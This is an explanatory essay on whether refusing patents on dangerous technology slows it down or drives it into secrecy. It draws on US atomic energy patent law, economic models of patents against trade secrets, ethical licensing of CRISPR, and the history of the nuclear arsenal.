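# Does refusing patents on a dangerous technology slow it down or drive it into secrecy?

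## What a patent gives, and what refusing one leaves in place

A patent is a temporary right that a government gives an inventor to stop other people from making, using or selling an invention. Legislatures sometimes forbid patents on a whole kind of invention, and such a rule is called a *patent bar*. Since 1946, for example, United States federal law has barred patents on inventions that have no use except in an atomic weapon. Lawmakers could write a similar bar for other dangerous technology, such as hazardous techniques in artificial intelligence (AI), but whether they should depends on what a bar does. Inventors would lose a reward, which might slow the work down, but they would also lose a reason to publish, so the work might continue in secret.

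### The patent bargain

What the owner of a US patent holds, according to the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), is a "right to exclude". The owner can sue in federal court anyone who makes, uses, sells or imports the invention without permission. The right generally lasts twenty years from the date of the application, provided the owner keeps paying maintenance fees, and after that anyone may use the invention. (Until Congress changed the rule in 1994, the term was seventeen years from the grant, as the notes to the U.S. Code's *Contents and term of patent; provisional rights* record. Older court opinions therefore speak of seventeen years.)

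In return for this right, the inventor must describe the invention in the application fully enough for a person skilled in the field to make and use it, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974). Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that years of exclusive use were a large concession, which the government willingly makes because it assumes disclosure will stimulate further advances. The Court did not test that assumption and did not need to.

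How much a patent document reveals depends on how much people can learn from the product itself. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, describes a copper-based hull paint that let Navy ships stay at sea for eighteen months instead of docking about every six. The Navy's patent counsel testified in 1950 that he could hand anyone a barrel of the paint and defy them to analyse and make it within a reasonable time, but that a patent application for it was "a book which tells the complete story". Without the patent document, the public loses nearly all access to the method behind an invention like this, but much less when the invention is a machine that any competitor can buy and take apart.

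According to the USPTO, a patent owner's freedom to use the invention depends on other people's patents and any other laws that apply, so someone may patent a new explosive and still need a licence to manufacture it. Refusing a patent, in turn, takes away none of the freedoms the inventor had before applying. The inventor may still continue the research, sell the product, publish the method or tell nobody.

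The law also protects inventions that are kept secret. A *trade secret* is valuable information that the law protects against theft for as long as its owner keeps it confidential. *Kewanee* concerned the secrets of Harshaw Chemical, which began research in 1949 on synthetic crystals that detect radiation. By 1966, after spending more than $1 million, it could grow one seventeen inches across. Former employees then joined a new company, Bicron, which grew a crystal of the same size within about eight months of its founding. Harshaw had no patent on its processes, but the Supreme Court held that Ohio could protect the company's secrets against people who had learned them in confidence.

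Trade secret law does not protect against a rival who invents the same thing independently or works backward from the finished product (reverse engineering). Burger compared patent law to a barrier and trade secret law to a sieve. But trade secret law also covers things that nobody can patent, so it still applies where patents are barred. Burger observed that the holder of an unpatentable discovery has no reason to apply for a patent, whether or not trade secret law exists, and this is true of every inventor in a barred field.

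### Four measures that governments can take

People often confuse refusing a patent with harsher controls, three of which are relevant here. A *secrecy order* suspends a patent application and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention. *Classification* restricts who may see information, and the government enforces it with criminal penalties. A ban makes the work itself illegal.

| Measure | Removes exclusive rights? | Forbids publication? | Forbids the work? |
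|---|---|---|---|
| Patent bar | Yes | No | No |
| Secrecy order | Yes, while the order lasts | Yes | No |
| Classification | Not directly, though no patent can issue on a text that must stay secret | Yes | No, though only approved people may see the information |
| Ban on the activity | No; a patent may exist that its owner cannot lawfully use | No | Yes |

The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* requires the Commissioner of Patents to order an invention kept secret and withhold the patent when a defence agency decides that publishing the application would harm national security. In peacetime a secrecy order lasts up to a year, and the agency can have it renewed. An inventor who discloses anyway may lose the invention and any claim against the government. An inventor who complies can claim compensation, but the House committee thought this right "more illusory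 than real" because it had heard of only 29 administrative claims since 1945. The armed services' patent board had requested more than 41,000 orders.

Withholding a patent does not stop work on the invention. The Conductron Corporation made radar-absorbing tiles for the F-111 aircraft while its patent application for them was under a secrecy order, which the government imposed in 1963 and lifted in 1975.

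Secrecy orders reach only people who apply for patents. The committee described a private inventor as choosing between publishing without ownership and applying at the risk of government confiscation. A patent bar removes the reason to apply, so the government loses its chance to read the application. Unless the law adds another duty to report, officials may know less about a field where patents are barred than about an ordinary one.

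Under President Carter's 1978 executive order, officials could not classify private research that drew on no classified information unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in the result. Atomic energy information is the exception, because Congress put it in a special category, *Restricted Data*, which is secret from its creation, whoever produced it, unless the government releases it.

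### The atomic energy acts

In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the U.S. Congress used all of these tools on nuclear technology except the secrecy order, which belongs to patent law. Section 11 barred patents on any invention "useful solely in the production of fissionable material" (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium). It also barred patents on inventions useful solely in applying such material, or atomic energy, to "a military weapon". The Act revoked existing patents of both kinds, with compensation. An invention that also had other uses could still be patented, but the patent gave its owner no rights over the barred uses.

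Newman and Miller's *Patents and Atomic Energy* described the section as a head-on collision between security and private property, and no other part of the Act was fought over so bitterly. The wartime bomb project had taken nearly the opposite approach. The government secretly tried to collect the patent rights for itself as a means of control, as Wellerstein recounts in *Patenting the bomb*.

The bar came with two provisions that complicate any simple account of its effect:

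- Inventors had to report. Anyone who made an invention useful in producing fissionable material or in atomic weapons had sixty days to send a complete description to the new Atomic Energy Commission, unless a patent application already contained one. Willful failure could bring up to two years in prison.
- Inventors could still be rewarded. The Commission could grant a cash award to someone who had reported an invention and had no other right to compensation, taking into account its novelty, its importance and the use actually made of it. The bar therefore replaced a market reward with a discretionary one.

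Other sections went much further than the patent bar. Section 4 made it a crime for private parties to produce fissionable material, with narrow exceptions, and section 6 did the same for making atomic weapons without authority. Section 10 created Restricted Data, with penalties up to death for disclosing it with intent to injure the United States. Yet Congress wanted the knowledge to grow under its control. Section 6 also stated that it did not prohibit research on military weapons, and the Act's first listed programme was to assist and foster private research. Because the criminal law arrived with the patent bar and is enough to explain the absence of private bomb-makers after 1946, that absence is no evidence about the patent bar's effect.

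The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the bar on patents for producing nuclear material but kept it for weapons. Under section 151, now *42 U.S.C. § 2181* (in OpenJurist's edition), no patent may be granted for an invention "useful solely" in using special nuclear material (the newer term for plutonium, enriched uranium and the like) or atomic energy "in an atomic weapon". As before, a patent on an invention that also has other uses gives no rights over its use in weapons.

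The duty to report survived, and it now extends well beyond the inventions barred from patenting. It covers any invention useful in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy, including in civilian reactors. Since 1961 inventors have had 180 days to file a report, and the government must in general keep the reports confidential. A patent application still serves in place of a report, and the patent office must show such applications to the Department of Energy, which has inherited this task. Inventors must therefore still describe weapon inventions that no one may patent, but only officials read the descriptions.

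The word "solely" makes the bar in both statutes narrow. The patent office refused a patent on a fuel pellet for laser fusion because such pellets had served mainly in weapons development. In *In re Brueckner* (1980), Judge Miller reversed the refusal because the pellet had some use outside weapons. The Department of Energy itself had argued for this reading. A similar bar would probably cover very few AI techniques, since most methods that could do harm also have some harmless use. To have much effect on AI, it would need a broader test, such as the invention's principal purpose, the test Miller rejected for atomic energy.

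### What a bar might do

The *suppression claim* is that refusing patents on a technology reduces work on it. This claim relies on the *incentive effect*, in which people do less research when the expected reward for it falls.

The Supreme Court considered a version of this claim in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980), which concerned a patent on a genetically engineered bacterium that breaks down crude oil. Opponents urged the Court to weigh the dangers of genetic research. Burger, again writing for the majority, answered that refusing patents was "not likely to put an end to genetic research or to its attendant risks". Scientists had already done a great deal of this research without knowing whether they could patent the results. At most, he wrote, patentability would determine whether hope of reward sped the research up or "want of incentives" slowed it down. He added that Congress could exclude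 such organisms from patenting, and cited the atomic weapons bar as a precedent.

People who doubt the suppression claim often find this quotation convenient, but it supports only half of their case, since a slower pace is what many supporters of a bar would hope for. The Court's evidence was also thin. The patent examiner had already allowed Chakrabarty's claims to the process of making the bacteria, and Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that nobody was contesting those. Researchers before 1980 may have doubted that they could patent an organism while still expecting to patent the method of making it.

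Evidence that refusing patents slows a technology would have to show fewer researchers, less money or slower technical progress than in a comparable field where patents remained available. The slowdown should begin when the refusals begin and ideally reverse when they end. It should also appear where the work itself is not banned. A fall in the number of patents doesn't show that work has slowed, because refusing patents reduces their number by definition.

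The *secrecy claim* holds that when patents are refused, the work continues in secret. To support it, an investigator has to show that staff, budgets or products hold up while public descriptions of the work become scarcer. Signs of greater secrecy include fewer technical papers, tighter confidentiality agreements and separate teams unknowingly solving the same problem. But some firms choose secrecy even when they could get a patent. Justice Marshall, concurring in *Kewanee*, had "no doubt" that trade secret protection, which has no time limit, already drew some inventors away from the patent system. Only the additional secrecy counts as an effect of refusing patents.

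A third possibility is that refusing patents changes little. Researchers may work for government contracts, scientific credit or the advantage of being first to market, and patents may never have mattered much to them. If so, the amounts of research and publication should both follow their earlier trends after the bar. A small or noisy study can miss a real effect, so the data have to be good enough to reveal a change that would matter.

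Refusing patents may also free others to copy. Justice Douglas, dissenting in *Kewanee*, argued that every article without a valid patent is in the public domain and open to imitation. The majority allowed more protection for secrets but left rivals free to reverse-engineer. The 1946 Act deliberately permitted some copying by removing patent owners' rights over the use of their inventions in atomic research, so that other researchers could use them without a licence. Evidence of this outcome would be more organisations using an invention, sooner or more cheaply than they would have under a patent. Such evidence can appear only where the invention's workings are visible or somebody publishes them. For a dangerous technique, this is the worst result for anyone who wanted the refusal of patents to slow its spread.

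These outcomes can occur together and are easy to confuse. A bar on patents might persuade some firms to leave a field and the rest to stop publishing. Economists often measure *follow-on inventions*, which build on an earlier invention, by counting the patents that cite it. That count can fall because people have stopped working in the area, because they cannot see the earlier invention, or because they have built on it in secret without patenting the results. To tell these apart, researchers need records of the work itself, such as payrolls, research budgets, products or archives that open decades later.

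## Economic theory: when losing a patent stops research and when it leads to secrecy

A firm that can't patent its research may still earn money from it. What the firm does next depends on three amounts. C is the cost of the research. P is what the firm expects to earn with a patent, after paying for the application. S is what it expects to earn without one, mostly by keeping the method secret but sometimes just by reaching the market first. P and S are averages over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability, so a one-in-four chance of earning $100 million counts as $25 million.

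While patents are available, the firm goes ahead if either P or S covers C, and it picks whichever pays more. A patent bar removes P and leaves the firm to compare S with C:

- If S is at least as large as P, the firm would not have applied for a patent anyway, and the bar changes nothing.
- If P exceeds S but S still covers C, the work continues without a patent, usually in secret.
- If P covers C but S does not, the work stops.
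- If neither covers C, no firm does the work for profit, with or without a bar.

Suppose that C is $10 million. A firm expects a new furnace process, which it would use only inside its own factory, to bring in $14 million with a patent and $16 million if kept secret. The firm keeps the process secret today and would do the same under a bar. A coating that rivals cannot easily analyse might bring in $25 million with a patent and $15 million without. Under a bar, the firm would still develop the coating but keep the recipe secret, and its profit would fall from $15 million to $5 million. A simple metal part might also bring in $25 million with a patent, but only $4 million without, because rivals can copy it on sight. The firm would not develop the part under a bar.

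If a government pays the $10 million itself and buys the result, the firm no longer has to make this calculation. A contractor that receives its costs and a fee with or without a patent has little reason to care about the patent. A cash award, like the one Congress offered nuclear inventors in 1946, adds to S. The firm with the metal part would have to expect an award of at least $6 million for the work to be worth doing.

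Most fields contain a mix of these projects, so a single patent bar can have several effects at once. The table applies the same $10 million cost to a field of 100 projects. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Project | Number | P ($m) | S ($m) | While patents are available | Under a bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process used only inside the factory | 30 | 14 | 16 | Firm keeps it secret | Firm keeps it secret |
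| Coating that rivals cannot easily analyse | 20 | 25 | 15 | Firm patents it | Firm keeps it secret |
| Machine that rivals need two years to copy | 5 | 25 | 12 | Firm patents it | Firm sells it, and rivals copy it |
| Simple part that rivals can copy at once | 20 | 25 | 4 | Firm patents it | Firm does not develop it |
| Work under government contract | 25 | – | – | Government pays | Government pays |

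The bar cuts the number of patented inventions from 45 to zero, but the number of projects falls only from 100 to 80, and the number that firms keep secret rises from 30 to 50. Someone who counted only patents would wrongly conclude that research had stopped, when it had shrunk by a fifth.

These totals depend heavily on S and on who pays for the projects. If engineers in the field changed jobs often, so that a coating brought in only $9 million without a patent, the bar would stop 40 projects instead of 20. If government contracts covered 90 of the 100 projects and the other ten were split in the same proportions as before, the bar would stop only two or three.

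The arithmetic treats each project as all or nothing, but a firm whose expected profit drops from $15 million to $5 million may keep the project and hire fewer people, or move its best staff to another field. A bar can therefore cause both secrecy and slower research. The arithmetic also assumes that the firm knows about the bar before spending the money. A firm that has already finished the research cannot recover C, so it will take any S above zero. A new bar should therefore affect secrecy almost immediately and the amount of research only later, as firms decide which projects to begin.

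Someone without a patent can also make the invention public instead of keeping it secret. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Trade Secrets in Innovation Policy* lists three options for an inventor: keep the invention secret, patent it or let it enter the public domain. If S is close to zero and the work is already done, an academic or a small inventor may as well publish for the credit, and others can then copy the invention for free.

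### What secrecy is worth

S depends mainly on how long rivals take to learn the method. They can learn some inventions just by looking at the product. Strandburg (2004), in *What Does the Public Get?*, called such inventions "self-disclosing" and the rest "non-self-disclosing". Secrecy cannot protect self-disclosing products such as the wheel and the paper clip, as Lemley (2008) observes, so the inventor gets a patent or nothing. The suppression claim is therefore strongest when the barred technology is self-disclosing, unless a head start in the market is enough to pay for the research. Such technologies are also the easiest to copy if somebody develops them anyway.

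Manufacturing processes are usually harder to see than products. Ganglmair and Reimers (2019), in *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation*, point out that this makes secrecy more attractive, because a patent on a hidden process discloses more that rivals could not have learned otherwise, and its owner has more trouble catching infringers. So a hidden process has a lower P as well as a higher S.

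Ganglmair and Reimers tested whether inventors act on this difference. From 1981 on, every US state except New York and North Carolina adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that strengthened the protection of secrets in most states. Because the states adopted it in different years, they can be compared. The researchers sorted about 1.45 million patents with priority dates between 1976 and 2008 by whether they claimed a process or a product. Where protection for secrets grew stronger, process patents fell disproportionately. The effect was largest among individual inventors and small firms.

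This is decent evidence that a change in S relative to P moves inventions in or out of the patent system. But nobody can count secrets directly, so Ganglmair and Reimers infer them from the missing patents. They also studied a rise in S, which a patent bar does not cause. They cite Png, who found that firms spent more on research and development where the law protected secrets better. If that is right, firms do some research only because they can keep the results secret.

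Difficult products, such as the Navy's hull paint, can stay secret too, at least for a while. But employees can take secrets with them when they leave, in memory or on laptops, as happened when Harshaw employees joined Bicron. More recently, the self-driving car company Waymo accused Uber of benefiting from files that an engineer had secretly downloaded before leaving to found a self-driving truck company. Uber later bought that company. Waymo and Uber settled in February 2018, five days into the trial.

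Trade secret law raises S by making this sort of thing expensive. *Some Economics of Trade Secret Law* (Friedman, Landes and Posner, 1991) tries to explain why the protection stops where it does. In one of its examples, a competitor of the chemical company du Pont hired a pilot to photograph a du Pont plant under construction, hoping to work out the process. The flight was not a trespass, but the court held that it violated du Pont's rights. Had the competitor bought the finished product and analysed it, du Pont would have had no claim.

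S may be worth only a few months when several laboratories are close behind, because rivals may discover the method independently. Friedman and colleagues add that, under US law as it stood in 1991, someone who later invented the same thing could patent it and drive the first inventor out of the market. A patent bar removes this danger, because the later inventor cannot get a patent either. Secrecy may therefore be worth somewhat more in a barred field than in an ordinary one. If so, estimates of S from ordinary industries would overstate how much work a bar stops.

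### Three accounts of the choice

In *Kewanee*, Chief Justice Burger called it "remote indeed" that an inventor with a patentable invention would rely on secrecy. Friedman and colleagues thought he was wrong, and Hall, Helmers and colleagues (2013) set the two passages side by side at the head of their own paper. (Surveys of firms, which a later section covers, also go against Burger.)

Friedman and colleagues argue without a formal model and assume that inventors choose between patents and secrecy only by comparing returns. Inventors may keep a patentable invention secret because it is worth too little to justify a patent. The cost of a patent application is largely fixed, while the cost of guarding a secret grows with what a thief would gain, so secrecy is cheaper for modest inventions. They may also keep a patentable invention secret because they expect rivals to take much longer than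 the patent term to find the same thing. Inventors whose invention does not qualify for a patent will keep it secret if rediscovery looks slow enough to make secrecy profitable.

They defend secrecy in this last case as a test of whether the patent office was right to reject the invention as obvious. If someone else comes up with it the next year, the office was right and the inventor's reward ends. If nobody does, the office was mistaken and the inventor earns roughly what a patent would have paid. This defence does not apply to a patent bar on dangerous technology, where lawmakers refuse the patent because of what the invention can do. Under such a bar, an inventor who keeps the secret for thirty years earns a reward that the bar was supposed to withhold, and the inventions that are hardest to rediscover earn the most.

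Friedman and colleagues also make an argument that gives some support to the claim that refusing patents slows a technology down. Firms rush to invent because a patent goes to whoever is first, even by a day. Without patents, a firm gains much less from such a small lead. Friedman and colleagues reason that if an invention is rapidly becoming cheaper to develop, rivals will soon be able to develop it too, so the secret will not last and firms have less reason to hurry. A bar on patents should therefore cause the most delay in technologies whose development costs are falling fast. Friedman and colleagues welcomed this delay because it would reduce wasted effort, but did not claim to know whether it would be the right amount.

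Horstmann, MacDonald and Slivinski (1985), in *Patents as Information Transfer Mechanisms*, built a formal model in which a patent also conveys information. The firm that wins an innovation race knows how much a competitor could earn by entering the market, but the competitor does not. A patent forbids an exact copy, but the competitor may still be able to make something similar at a profit. It decides whether to try after seeing whether the winner takes out a patent. According to Anton and Yao's (2004) summary in *Little patents and big secrets*, the winner does best by patenting only some of the time, and the competitor stays out when it sees a patent and imitates when it does not. If the winner patented every time, the competitor would learn nothing from a patent about whether imitation would be profitable.

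If patents were barred, the winner would lose both this way of warning competitors off and the protection against exact copies. The competitor could no longer infer anything from a missing patent and would have to rely on its general knowledge of the field. Anton and Yao think the model fits best where patents are strong, because the competitor in the model never risks copying a patented invention.

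Their own model allows for weak patents and partial disclosure. Two firms sell the same product. The leader has found a cheaper way to make it, and only the leader knows how much cheaper. The leader decides whether to patent the method and how much of it to disclose. The follower may then use the disclosed part, at the risk of paying damages if there is a patent, and finally both firms choose how much to produce. The leader wants the follower to believe that its costs are very low, because a follower that expects tough competition produces less. But to convince the follower, the leader has to reveal some of the method, which lowers the follower's costs too.

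The outcome depends on how much the follower expects to pay in damages, as a share of its sales. Anton and Yao call this share *g*. An even chance of having to pay a 20 per cent royalty gives a *g* of 0.1. Suppose also that the old method costs $60 a unit, and that the market price starts at $100 and falls by a dollar with each unit the two firms sell. Anton and Yao's equations then divide inventions into three ranges:

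- If the new method costs between about $54 and $60, the leader patents it and discloses all of it. The follower does not copy it, because the saving is too small to justify the legal risk.
- If it costs between about $35 and $54, the leader patents it but discloses only part. The follower copies that part, and the damages it expects to pay work like a licence fee.
- If it costs less than about $35, the leader does not patent it and discloses less.

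Disclosure drops sharply at $35. A leader with a unit cost just above $35 reveals enough for the follower to produce at about $45 a unit, while a leader just below it reveals only enough for about $54. Below $35, the leader's cost advantage is so large that it makes its money from its own sales and gives up little by forgoing damages. Once *g* rises above a third, however, the leader patents even the largest inventions.

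Where patents are weak, a bar would therefore mostly deprive the public of patents on small and medium inventions, since the leader would not have patented the large ones anyway. Setting *g* to zero amounts to a bar. An inventor with a cost of $55 would then hold something back, but an inventor with a cost of $30 would reveal slightly more than before, enough for the follower to produce at $45 instead of $51, because inventors could no longer show strength by turning down a patent. It would be unwise to rely on real firms to calculate this finely, but the result shows that a bar need not increase secrecy for every invention. The size of an invention here is only the amount by which it cuts costs, so a large invention is not necessarily a dangerous one.

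Firms sometimes disclose inventions they have not patented. Between 1913 and 1915, the Ford Motor Company let journalists write at length about its new moving assembly line, which it had not patented, and one series of articles became a 440-page book. The book did not contain everything a rival needed to make the system work. Anton and Yao suggest that Ford may have wanted competitors to see how low its costs were and avoid competing with it.

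Anton and Yao's model starts when the invention already exists, so it does not include C and cannot predict whether a patent bar would stop research. That prediction requires comparing S with C, and theory alone does not provide their values.

### When the patent is the brake

A bar on patents also means that no patent owner can stop other people from using an invention, so it can speed up the use of existing inventions while discouraging work on new ones.

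The company Myriad Genetics used its patents on BRCA1 and BRCA2, two human genes that affect the risk of cancer, to keep competitors from offering wider and cheaper tests (Feeney, Cockbain and Sterckx, 2021, *Ethics, Patents and Genome Editing*). In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that human genes are not patentable, and Myriad lost its monopoly. Competitors could then offer tests, but Myriad kept an advantage because the ruling did not give them access to the large private database of gene variants it had built up.

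In the United States, a patent owner may be able to hold back research as well as sales. Strandburg complained that recent court decisions had narrowed the exemption for experiments so much that even basic university research could infringe.

Some owners have tried to use this power for the public good. The Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre, owns important patents on CRISPR, a tool for editing genes. In September 2016 it announced that it had licensed them to the agricultural company Monsanto with three prohibitions, which *The rise of the ethical license* (Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues, 2017) describes. Monsanto may not make gene drives, which spread an altered gene quickly through a population, or sterile seeds, which farmers would have to buy every year. It also may not do research aimed at selling tobacco products. An earlier licence to Editas Medicine forbids that company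 to modify human embryos or germ cells for any purpose.

Kevin Esvelt, a scientist at MIT, planned to go further and enforce patents on gene drives against academics who used the technique without disclosing their research plans and the safety issues. The patents would then serve to make researchers disclose their work.

Guerrini and colleagues argue that patent licences with ethical restrictions are quicker than legislation, since only the patent owner has to agree, and firmer than professional guidelines, since courts can enforce the licences. They concede that the restrictions make a licence less valuable and that an owner who needs the money may refuse to "play ethicist". They describe no case in which an ethical term prevented a harmful use.

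Shobita Parthasarathy, a scholar of patent policy at the University of Michigan, wants governments to do this instead. She called for formal, comprehensive regulation of gene editing through the patent system, alongside other kinds of regulation, according to the Ford School's *Shobita Parthasarathy calls for patent regulation in rapidly-advancing gene editing* (2018). She modelled this on how Congress had treated atomic energy. As Feeney and colleagues describe the plan, an advisory committee would help decide which inventions could have ordinary patents, which should carry compulsory licences (permission that the owner has to grant) and which should get no patent.

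Refusing to patent an invention rules out restricting it through licences, because a ban written into a licence is enforceable only while someone holds a valid patent. The refusal can then restrain the invention only by making the research unprofitable. It is therefore a poor choice where the technique already exists and is cheap to use, and a careful patent owner would do more good there.

But it is hard to guarantee that a patent's owner will be careful. Feeney and colleagues object that ethical licensing is voluntary, that owners may disagree or change their minds when they see a chance to profit, and that nobody elected them. Myriad had the same legal power as the Broad Institute and used it to protect its sales. Parthasarathy's committee would have more democratic legitimacy, but Feeney and colleagues think it would bring back the slow arguments that make ordinary regulation so difficult.

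Patents are also territorial, so an owner can sue only in countries that have granted one. Feeney and colleagues note that a company may choose not to apply for a patent in a country that attaches ethical conditions. They propose to amend the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property so that a country could refuse a patent unless the owner accepted certain limits on its use worldwide. They also suggest licensing third parties to bring and pay for lawsuits against rogue clinics, though this too would work only where a patent was in force.

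Patents also expire. Guerrini and colleagues count this in favour of ethical licences, because the limited term gives lawmakers time to write permanent rules. But expiry is a serious weakness if a technique is still dangerous after twenty years, since the legal restraint ends and the published instructions remain. Anyone willing to ignore the patent can use those instructions long before it expires. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, disregarding established ethical and legal guidelines. A patent suit is unlikely to deter a researcher prepared to do that.

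## The case of nuclear weapons: did the patent bar slow the work?

The US arsenal grew from 9 nuclear warheads in 1946, when the patent bar began, to 31,255 in 1967, so the bar did not stop the work. Whether it slowed the work is harder to tell, because revenue from patents had never funded nuclear weapons.

### Who paid, who owned the inventions and who could buy them

The Manhattan Project, a wartime programme that the US Army took over in 1942, built the first atomic bombs. Newman and Miller described it as "financed entirely at public expense". Universities and companies did much of the work under government contracts, which settled who would own any inventions. In its official history, the Manhattan District (1946), the Army organisation in charge, described two standard clauses. Under the "long form", a contractor could patent and keep its inventions, as long as the government could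 use them for defence. Under the "short form", a government officer alone decided whether to seek a patent and who would own it.

In the summer of 1942, President Roosevelt ordered officials to control as much of the atomic bomb project as they could through patents. They renegotiated long-form contracts into short-form ones and backdated the change to the day each contract took effect. By the end of 1946, the Manhattan District's patent division was overseeing 2,424 contracts and subcontracts. It had recorded 5,600 inventions and approved 2,100 of them for patent applications.

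Companies reacted to these terms differently. Du Pont, which built and ran the Hanford plutonium plant, insisted on having no patent rights there, although it accepted the standard clauses in its other contracts. General Electric asked to keep inventions that were of no importance to the project. Some production contracts gave the contractor the sole licence for uses outside the project. Contractors like General Electric evidently valued patents for what they might sell to other customers. The 1946 bar did not affect those rights, because it covered only weapons and fissionable material.

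No private market for weapons appeared after the war, because the 1946 Act let only the government use them. Under a 1910 law, inventors already could not withhold an invention that the government wanted, and a court set the royalty. Newman and Miller concluded that refusing such an inventor a patent took away "nothing of practical value". Newman had been counsel to the Senate committee that drafted the Act, so he had some reason to play down its costs. But the argument is hard to fault, because with or without a patent, the inventor had one possible customer and a public body would set the price.

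The government did pay a few inventors. *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb* reports that in 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission settled on payments of $100,000 each to Glenn Seaborg and the colleagues who had worked out the chemistry of plutonium with him. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, thinks the patents would have been worth much more on a commercial market. After a dispute over royalties, which Simone Turchetti describes in *Slow Neutrons*, Enrico Fermi and his associates received $300,000 for a method of making radioactive substances that they had patented in 1940. But both groups had done most of the work before they had any contract with the bomb project, and they were paid many years later, so these payments are not evidence that government awards can replace patents as an incentive.

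### Why officials wanted patents on the bomb

Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told the public on the day of the Hiroshima attack that officials had taken control of patents to keep the weapon out of enemy hands. Picker (2014), a law professor at the University of Chicago, points out that the government can hardly have believed that a country willing to attack the United States would respect its patents. Newman and Miller made fun of the scheme, observing that anyone who built a private atomic bomb would be infringing the property of the American people and could face a civil suit.

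Wellerstein's explanation is that officials were thinking about who would control atomic energy after the war, and no law yet covered the subject. In *Patenting the bomb*, he describes the patent programme as an improvised attempt at legal control by administrators using two existing tools, the monopoly a patent confers and a law that let the government keep patent applications secret.

Officials were worried about particular inventors. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had invented the nuclear reactor with Fermi and tried to use his ownership of the idea to gain influence over how officials ran the project. General Leslie Groves, the project's head, told him to sign over his rights or leave, and Szilard signed. French physicists were a bigger worry. Frédéric Joliot and Hans von Halban had applied for patents on a reactor in 1939, and Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime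 research, wrote to the Commissioner of Patents about them in March 1942. Wellerstein explains in *This Week in Nuclear History* that granting the patents would have published the idea and given foreigners a claim on American reactors, while fighting them might have meant discussing atomic energy in open court. The Commissioner suggested using a law from the First World War to declare the applications secret, and Bush had this done.

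Captain Robert Lavender, the project's chief patent adviser, gave the Senate a third reason for the programme. He expected engineers outside the project to rush to file patent applications as soon as the bomb went off, and he wanted the government to file first.

All of these officials were trying to keep private owners from gaining power over the technology. None of them used patents to encourage research or worried that scientists would stop work without them. Once the 1946 Act had made private bomb-making a crime, the government's patents served little purpose, and Wellerstein calls them "inadequate, if not unnecessary" in hindsight. WVIA's *The Rush to Patent the Atomic Bomb*, a radio story based on his research, reports that as far as he can tell, they had basically no effect on the course of history. If some 2,100 patent applications made no difference to nuclear weapons, refusing patents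 probably made little difference either.

### The arsenal under the bar

The warhead totals up to 1960 and all the yields in the table come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The later totals come from the department's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024).

| Year | Warheads | Total yield (megatons) |
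|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.5 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 339 |
| 1958 | 7,345 | 17,304 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 20,491 |
| 1967 | 31,255 | 12,786 |
| 1989 | 22,217 | 4,743 |
| 2023 | 3,748 | not given |

As the number of weapons grew, their average yield also rose, from about 20 kilotons in 1946 to about 1.1 megatons in 1960, a factor of 55. It then fell as the military bought smaller weapons. Norris (2013) estimates in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* that the United States built about 66,500 warheads of roughly 100 types. Two government weapons laboratories designed them, with Los Alamos responsible for 77 types and Livermore for 23.

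Norris attributes the arsenal's growth to rivalry between the armed services, a belief that technical superiority would bring security, and an idea of deterrence broad enough to justify almost any weapon. In 1956 and 1957 an Army general told Congress that the Army alone needed 151,000 nuclear weapons. Such demand has nothing to do with patents. The patent bar was still in force when the arsenal later shrank by 88 per cent from its peak, so it does not explain the growth or the decline.

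The 1954 Act offers a partial test, because it restored patents for inventions used in producing nuclear material but not for weapons. If the lack of patents had been holding back the supply of material, the arsenal might have grown faster afterwards. It grew almost sixfold between 1950 and 1954 and just over fourfold in the next four years. These figures give no sign that the lack of patents had slowed the work, but they are weak evidence, since a new method takes years to affect the number of warheads and the government went on paying for the work in any case.

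Other countries also built nuclear weapons without relying on patent income. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. In each case the government ordered the work, paid for it and received the weapons, so nobody had to recover the cost through patents. Britain, like the United States, had required everyone on its wartime project to assign their inventions to the state. Norris notes that the Soviet Union eventually matched every American advance, from the hydrogen bomb to more accurate missiles.

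France even granted a patent on the bomb itself, around 1950. The physicists who had applied for the reactor patents had filed the application in May 1939, and it covered the use of fission as an explosive, including in war. France tested its first bomb about ten years after granting the patent, by which time the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all tested theirs.

None of this isolates the effect of the American bar, because there was never a comparable period in which private inventors could patent and profit from nuclear weapons. Before 1946 the inventors were already signing away their rights. The 1946 Act then combined the patent bar with a government monopoly on materials, new secrecy rules and severe criminal penalties, and military spending on the weapons later rose sharply. If the bar discouraged a few private inventors with good ideas, the loss would not be visible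 in an arsenal growing this fast.

The record rules out the strongest version of the suppression claim, that refusing patents can stop even a weapon that a government is determined to buy. Refusal might still matter a great deal where private investors have to pay for development.

### Secrecy came before the bar

Refusing patents seems more likely to have driven nuclear weapons work into secrecy than to have slowed it, because the work expanded after 1946 while the public learned little about it. But scientists had started the secrecy themselves before the patent bar existed.

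German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. From February 1939, Szilard urged physicists in the United States, Britain and France to hold back results that might help Germany build a bomb. The effort failed at first, largely because the French group under Joliot kept publishing. In April 1940, American scientists agreed among themselves to withhold papers that could help Germany. In June the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to review papers on fission before journals printed them, according to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*. Sensitive papers went only to a limited number of researchers. The journals would eventually publish them with their original dates, so physicists could still claim credit for being first. This arrangement, which did not involve patents, removed much of the usual reason to publish quickly.

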